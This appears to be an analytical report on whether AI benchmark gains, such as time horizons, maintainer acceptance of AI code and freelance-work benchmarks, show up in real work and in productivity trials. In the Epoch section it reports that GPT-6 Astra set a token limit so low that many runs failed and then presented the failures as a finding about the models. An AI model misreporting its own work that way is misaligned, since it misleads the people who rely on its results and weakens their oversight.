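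METR tested whether irrelevant footage was responsible. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of relevant footage lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires no more steps than one about a short video. A long programming task, however, usually gives a model more chances to make a fatal mistake.

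A job's price can also fail to measure its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to how much the jobs paid. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in its own tasks. Such data can't support a forecast that models will soon handle jobs worth ten times as much. For benchmarks of this kind, METR recommends reporting the percentage score or the share of the money earned.

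The relation between task length and difficulty can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that took experts longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro barely showed this pattern. Its remaining errors may come from faulty questions or other difficulties unrelated to how long a question takes. A horizon trend on such a benchmark loses its meaning as scores approach the maximum, which is also when the estimated horizons would be longest.

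### Two checks close to software

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but 143 days on their own tasks, which is surprising because the two require similar skills. They suspect that the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench Verified are part of the reason, and they have some evidence for this.

SWE-bench task lengths are estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's paid programmers start without that knowledge, and Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates were too short for them, especially on the easiest tasks. Weak models succeed mainly on easy tasks, so their estimated time horizons are too short, and later progress looks faster than it is.

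Underestimating the horizons of early models could be enough to explain a faster measured trend. Suppose an early model has a true horizon of 20 minutes that is estimated at 5, while a model released 280 days later has a correctly measured horizon of 80 minutes. The true horizon then doubled every 140 days, but the measured horizon doubled every 70. Contamination may also make the measured trend faster, and nobody has yet separated the two causes.

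Cybersecurity provides a more recent comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the estimates in the table.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks since late 2024, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months |
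| The same, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months |

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either cyber trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of faster growth. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

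AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, both to keep models comparable and because success rates without a limit are too high to calculate a horizon. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes growth look slower than it would with a higher limit. But AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and if its time estimates for the longest tasks are too high, growth will look too fast.

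The similar doubling times for software and cybersecurity are good evidence that a trend in one field holds in closely related ones. They are weaker evidence about distant fields, because software and cybersecurity have much in common. Hacking tasks require programming skills, a computer can check whether an attack worked, and METR's collection includes some cybersecurity tasks.

### Which domains have benchmarks?

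METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. The strength of this evidence depends on how METR chose which domains to compare.

Benchmark tasks that are easy to score suit reinforcement learning, and METR adds that developers may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. It also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. The four metrics in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which include the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined maths index, have a similar emphasis.

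*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a November 2026 paper on robots that act as agents, argues that progress on software tasks benefited from four conditions that software "happens to satisfy" and that also underlie much of the recent progress elsewhere. Domains differ in their inputs, their outputs and how their results can be verified. If these conditions explain the fast growth, more benchmarks that meet them won't show what happens in domains that don't.

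An invented example shows how strong the selection effect could be. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months in half of all domains and every 20 months in the other half, and that researchers build a usable benchmark for 40% of the fast domains but only 5% of the slow ones. One in nine domains with benchmarks would then be slow. A comparison like METR's, in which only one series is slow, is therefore compatible with half of all domains being slow.

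METR's trend lines could also hide a plateau. They include only models that set a new record on the benchmark, so every line rises. If progress in a domain stopped after the latest record, the line would end there rather than flatten. To detect that, an analyst would have to check how long ago the last record was set and whether newer models had been tested.

Some evidence is less exposed to these problems. AISI selects domains for their importance to national security, not for expected progress, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every one it tested. AISI compared models with biology experts, who scored 38% on its questions, and chemistry experts, who scored 48%. Models passed the biologists by a wide margin, with chemistry close behind. The biologists' lower score may explain part of that order, since a model that did equally well in both subjects would pass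 them first. Computer use is also informative because models improved at it despite starting out very poor.

These findings make a doubling time of several months a reasonable first guess for another digital task with quick, checkable results. Nursing and management have no comparable series, so applying the same rate there relies on an assumption about what drives progress. METR notes that the date and speed of wider automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated. Fast progress on many benchmarks is little help in predicting that date if the slowest skills have no benchmark.

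## Do the gains survive the standards of real work?

Computer programs grade most of the benchmarks behind AI capability trends. In paid work, a client or colleague usually decides whether the result is acceptable, and may object to faults that no program checks for. Counting those faults lowers measured performance, but it slows the measured growth rate only if newer models improve faster at satisfying programs than at satisfying people.

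### Would maintainers accept the code?

Software allows a direct comparison because a program and a person can judge the same code. A software project's maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests, to accept. In March 2026, METR reported that four active maintainers had reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. These are three of the benchmark's 12 repositories and contain 95 of its 500 problems.

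Five models wrote the code, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. In a small earlier check, it had found that the tests rejected valid code on only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers accepted each pull request or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

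The maintainers also reviewed 47 pull requests, mixed in with the AI submissions, that people had written and the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only about 68% of these, so even good code often fails review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its code accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

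METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 decisions. By a rough calculation, the true rate could be between 55% and 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so it is large either way.

### Did acceptance rise more slowly?

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this result is much weaker. The table gives both results for different parts of the data, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number in the last column means acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

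| Data | Average gap in score | Gap in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in score is at least about four standard errors above zero in every row. The gap in growth is only 1.7 standard errors above zero for all models, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points a year. For state-of-the-art models, the interval runs from about −20 to 28, which is too wide to be useful. In scikit-learn, the estimated gap in growth is negative, although that could also be chance.

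Restricting the data to state-of-the-art models removes only GPT-5. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models', and GPT-5 was one of the last models in the series, so it lowers the end of the acceptance trend. Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore reflect one developer's priorities rather than a general difference between tests and reviewers.

Percentage-point gains are also a poor way to compare two scores that start at different levels, because the same improvement adds fewer points near 0% or 100%.

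Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Across all five models, the automated score rose by roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing code from every model, about 58% after the adjustment, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 fewer than the automated score. The measured difference was slightly smaller, at 9.6 points, so it doesn't show that maintainers were accepting a shrinking share of passing code.

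METR also converted both scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes under automated grading and 8 minutes under maintainer review. If both horizons double every four months, the one under maintainer review lags by about 11 months. But METR couldn't establish whether they grow equally fast. The doubling time under maintainer review could be anywhere from two months shorter to 158 months longer than under automated grading.

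### What do the tests miss?

An earlier METR study, published in August 2025, gives more detail on why working code can be unacceptable. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

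| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked but gave little evidence about the other faults. Four passing pull requests are too few for precise percentages. The result also conflicts less with the March study than it seems to, because all four pull requests lacked adequate tests, a fault METR had told maintainers to ignore in that study.

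A maintainer accepts code only if it meets every important standard, so a model's acceptance rate can stay low while each of its skills improves, and then rise quickly.

The reasons for rejection in the March study show some of this hidden progress. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more code accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its rejected code more often passed the tests and was rejected for poor quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality.

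Rejected code can still be useful. METR estimated that fixing a pull request that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original task took. These estimates were rough judgments by people who hadn't written the original code. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and a small company might accept code that they would reject.

### How far does the evidence on messy tasks reach?

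Kwa and colleagues at METR tested realism in a different way, by comparing messier tasks with cleaner ones. Models improved at a similar pace on both, and they found no plateau specific to the messier tasks.

This is the best evidence that growth carries over to messier work, but it covers a limited range of tasks. Every task in the comparison was scored automatically, so even the messiest ones weren't judged on qualities that a maintainer would check but a test suite would miss. Kwa and colleagues add that real tasks often involve other agents, limited resources and high reliability requirements.

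METR's researchers also read 63 failed runs by two older models, GPT-4 and o1. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to find relevant information themselves. If progress depends on clear feedback, growth could be slower on tasks without it, even though messiness made no visible difference within METR's collection of tasks.

### Whose working time measures a task?

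How long a task takes someone depends on what they already know. METR's time horizon is based on the times of people with relevant expertise but no knowledge of the particular task or code. On METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. AI agents did about as well on these as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours. If the same ratios held elsewhere, someone who knew the code might need only 7 to 24 minutes for them. A manager who compares the horizon with the hours of experienced staff will overestimate what the agent can do. If the horizon doubles every four months, a ratio of 5 to 18 means a delay of 9 to 17 months.

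That delay is constant only if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks. In an invented example, a newcomer spends three hours learning the code and then works as fast as the maintainer.

| Maintainer's time | Newcomer's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 |
| 4 hours | 7 hours | 1.75 |
| 40 hours | 43 hours | 1.08 |

If a model's horizon grows from the first row to the last, it doubles 3.7 times in a newcomer's time but 6.9 times in a maintainer's time, so the same progress looks nearly twice as fast when measured against the maintainer. Progress could also look slower against the maintainer, because a long project may depend on knowledge that takes a newcomer months to acquire. METR's comparison is too small to show which is more common.

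Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the threshold in their forecast partly because new employees typically begin to produce value after about that long. A system with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to acquire context as a new employee does.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Code review concerns only one occupation. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, test a wider range of work. In both, people compare an AI's output with a professional's, but the two benchmarks sample work differently.

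OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations, which include film editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers, by their economic weight. Experts compare the AI's work side by side with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which relays criticism from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that each prompt contains all the information the model needs. It also reports that experts agreed only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

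The RLI uses real freelance projects, such as a ring design, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

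The same model can score very differently on GDPval and the RLI. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but its automation rate on the RLI was 6.3%. Both benchmarks use paid work and human judges, so being realistic in these ways doesn't determine the score. The RLI has far more work in graphical programs for design, video and 3D modelling, which is difficult for agents. The two teams also used different judges and harnesses.

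A GDPval score of 84.9% also doesn't mean that a model can do 85% of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third benchmark. They expected progress on all three to correlate with usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

### How fast have these scores risen?

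The best GDPval score rose from roughly 74% in an earlier update to 84.9% with GPT-5.5, so the share of comparisons that the best model lost fell by about 42%. When OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it no longer included GDPval. In November, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor with longer assignments. That gain can't be added to the earlier scores because v2 uses different tasks.

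The RLI provides a clearer series. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the following rates.

| Model or stage | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate grew more than sixfold in about eight months. This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a program can grade. But the early rates are based on very few successes. Six out of 240 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, and 38 out of 240 with a rate of 12% to 21%.

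Extrapolating the same past improvement also gives very different forecasts depending on the scale. In the next eight months, the rate will reach 29% if it gains another 13.3 points, 58% if it repeats its past gain in log-odds, and 100% if it grows by the same factor again.

Some of that improvement came from changes other than better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models a stronger harness, with professional desktop software and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. Customers can use better harnesses too, so this is still real progress in what AI systems can deliver.

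The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace its human evaluators. Researchers calibrated the judge on earlier models, for which people had found an automation rate of 3.3%, then applied it to newer ones.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but exaggerated their progress. From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the human-judged rate grew about 2.5-fold, while the AI-judged rate grew about sixfold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The comparison covers few models, but it is the clearest known case of automated grading inflating a growth rate as well as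 a level.

Researchers can't convert these results into a time horizon, because success on the RLI doesn't fall as projects take professionals longer. Agents may take minutes to finish digital artwork that would take a professional many hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

Human judges have also found steady progress on simpler tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 workplace tasks. AI performance improved broadly and continuously instead of jumping in a few narrow areas. The study included only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so its results don't extend to the kind of work that makes up most of the RLI.

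### Work that depends on an organisation's habits

A freelance brief describes what a client wants, but much office work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down in one place. Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work of this kind, including graphic design and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers held the results to the same standards that Epoch expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

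The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

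Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps a benchmark difficult, but if Epoch did this with each new generation of models, it would hide the progress that matters to employers. Epoch could avoid this by keeping the old tasks and reporting how many have passed the threshold.

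In November, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a larger benchmark with context built in (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). One finance task requires an agent to search about 2,000 files in a simulated company takeover, according to Under30CEO. At launch, the best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, but one month is far too short a period for estimating a growth rate.

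### Could feedback and better prompting close the gap?

METR doesn't claim that its maintainer study shows a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the code. METR thinks that better prompting and other changes to the setup could solve many of the problems with code quality and project conventions.

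A strong objection to treating the 24-point gap as permanent is that many of the faults in METR's earlier study, such as missing documentation, are ones a reviewer can point out in a sentence. The RLI's critic agent likewise points out faults in the work. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved with the critic, but it introduced other changes at the same time, so the critic's separate effect is unclear.

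Developers have begun giving such instructions themselves. In a note to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that on the coding benchmark FrontierCode it told the model to follow project conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the benchmark's main set, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI mentions the instruction only for Astra, so some of the gain may come from the prompt.

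If a better prompt helps every model equally, it raises acceptance once without changing the growth rate. If newer models make better use of feedback, acceptance will rise faster than one-attempt tests show. Researchers could check which is happening by giving several generations of models the same reviewer comments and measuring how much human time each needs to reach an acceptable result. METR suggests a similar comparison between AI agents and people, timing both until the code is finished.

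## Do the gains appear in results once systems are in use?

Reviewers of AI-written code judge one piece of work at a time. Employers and governments usually care about later results, such as how much software a company ships or how quickly a laboratory finishes its research. Those results also depend on which tasks people give to the AI, how long they spend checking its work, what else limits production, and how many people use the tools.

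### From capability to output

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an AI system completes it with probability p, and prompting and checking take c hours. If the person redoes failed attempts by hand, the expected time with AI is:

c + (1 − p)·T

AI saves time only if prompting and checking take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take without AI. For a two-hour task with a 50% success rate, half an hour of prompting and checking cuts the expected time to 90 minutes, but a full hour saves no time. In his January note for METR, Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. People may have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

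The rest of the job also limits the gain. If AI makes a share s of the job g times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If AI makes half of a job ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. The whole job can never become more than twice as fast, because the other half still takes the same time. When the speedup on the AI's half doubles from 2 to 4, the whole job gets 20% faster, but when it doubles from 8 to 16, the job gets only 6% faster. Exponential progress on part of a job can therefore produce slowing growth in output. Extending AI to more of the job has a much larger effect. If the tenfold speedup applied to 90% of the job instead of 50%, the whole job would be 5.3 times faster than without AI.

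The formula assumes that a worker needs both halves in fixed proportions. A researcher might instead run many cheap experiments and spend less time planning each one. Economists describe this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed. Kwa (2026) uses this equation for a researcher's total output, relative to output without AI:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

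β is the share of time the researcher originally spent coding, and g is the speedup on coding. The table shows the results when coding took half the time and becomes ten times faster.

| σ | Increase in total output | Highest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.25 | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 0.5 | 2.3x | 4x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit |

Average output also depends on how many people use a tool. If the tool raises each user's output by 30% and a third of employees use it, average output rises by 10%. If everyone else then starts using it, the total gain reaches 30%, even if the model hasn't improved.

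### Trials with programmers

Random assignment prevents keen or capable workers from choosing AI more often and making it look better than it is. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomized trial of AI use, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

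Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They defined the tasks before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so writing more lines of code or splitting the work into smaller pieces could not by themselves improve the result.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of the codebases contributed to the slowdown, and that AI may well help on new or unfamiliar projects. The tasks, which took two hours on average, were also long for the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour on METR's tasks, measured against people who didn't know the code.

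METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

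METR believes AI now helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but it calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

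The developers and tasks missing from the trial are probably those that benefit most, so the estimated speedup is probably too low. This bias will grow as AI improves and more people refuse to work without it. A series of such trials would therefore understate how fast the speedup grew.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) is a reanalysis that adjusts for the missing tasks and developers. Its estimate of the speedup rises from 6% to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large effects.

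METR (2026) also tried a method that needs no control group. It collected 5,305 records of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The method counts the full human time for a task as time saved, even if nobody would have bothered to do the task by hand.

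### The novice biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had internet access only, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

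Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

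After seeing the data, the researchers chose to analyze all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of them. The evidence suggests a modest benefit, though there may be none.

These models had done well on biology benchmarks. One possible reason for the gap is that the benchmarks use questions written by experts and do not test manual skills. Another is that beginners did not use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues could not separate these explanations. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, and people who were struggling may have asked for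 more help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

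The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. Because some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months whose use had not changed. Among the 564 developers with enough data, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as their use accumulated.

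Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The average gain ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Developers knew the target and could have split their work into more pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured how valuable the added code was.

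The study also found that human review, which AI did not speed up, grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so the number with such a comment grew only about 1.7-fold. The company handled most of the other pull requests through automated review and approvals without comment.

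Output in this company therefore rose partly because people checked less of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would not reveal problems that build up slowly, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

The gain also depended on the age of the repository. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Applying the result to another company therefore requires knowing its mix of old and new repositories. If these estimates hold there, the company would gain about 15% if nine tenths of its work is in old repositories, but about 41% if nine tenths is in new ones. The company in the study also encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates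 as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), economists at MIT and Wharton, combined public data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

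| Output per developer | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Comparing developers with others from a year earlier avoids a control group whose members secretly use AI, but anything else that changed during the year could be mistaken for an effect of AI. This is less of a concern because Demirer and colleagues found no similar effect when they repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

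The number of new apps rose overall across Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The added apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for themselves.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work at each later stage, so more code is of limited use without more human effort to review and release it. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

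### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and σ is 1, Kwa's equation implies that their total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. His central estimate is a factor of 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with him.

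Starting from the amount of code makes the result less sensitive to σ. With fixed proportions, researchers who spent half their time coding could have used at most twice as much code, so an eightfold increase suggests some flexibility. At a σ of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible. That judgment is hard to reconcile with Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25, although they studied different people and stages of work.

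Kwa's argument is weaker if the new code is less valuable than the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives a gain in research output of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write many programs that contribute little.

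When output per researcher rises, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by less, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule that a 2.8-fold gain in output per researcher speeds up overall progress 1.8-fold. This would be compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace.

Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could change the share even if the work stayed the same. The index also doesn't measure how much research the company completes. The share grew more than 26-fold in six months, but it can't quadruple from here because it can't exceed 100%.

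OpenAI measures whether its agents succeed at real research tasks, which is closer to capability than to research output. From March to October, the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46%. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, that rise corresponds to 1.8 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or about one every four months. Naam reads OpenAI's results as flat in 2026, but he relies on only about four months of data. OpenAI both built and judged the agents. If its staff gave newer agents harder work, the success rate would understate their progress.

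### Which results give a growth rate?

The biology trial and METR's transcripts each provide a measurement at only one date. The other sources allow some comparison over time, but in every case other things changed along with the models.

| Source | What it compares | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's two programming trials | Early and late 2025 | Developers, tasks and pay |
| He and colleagues | Every month for 28 months | Experience with AI, amount of use and code review |
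| Demirer and colleagues | Three generations of tools | How and where developers use the tools |
| Anthropic's merged code | Quarters | Length and value of the code |
| Anthropic's automation index | February and August 2026 | Possibly the models' ratings |
| OpenAI's research tasks | March to October 2026 | Possibly the mix of tasks |

He and colleagues have the longest series. Pull requests per developer doubled in a little over a year, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would have grown about tenfold. The number of pull requests and the length of a task are different quantities, so this difference doesn't show that capability grew more slowly in the company than on benchmarks. The series also doesn't show how output will respond to the next model, because He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of growing use. When they tested an invented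 model release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

Anthropic's merged code grew faster, from 2.5 times the earlier level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. The same square-root calculation would imply that researchers' output rose from 1.6 to 2.8 times its earlier level, or by about 80% in half a year. This is a growth rate in deployment, but it assumes that the square-root equation holds and that new code is as useful as old code.

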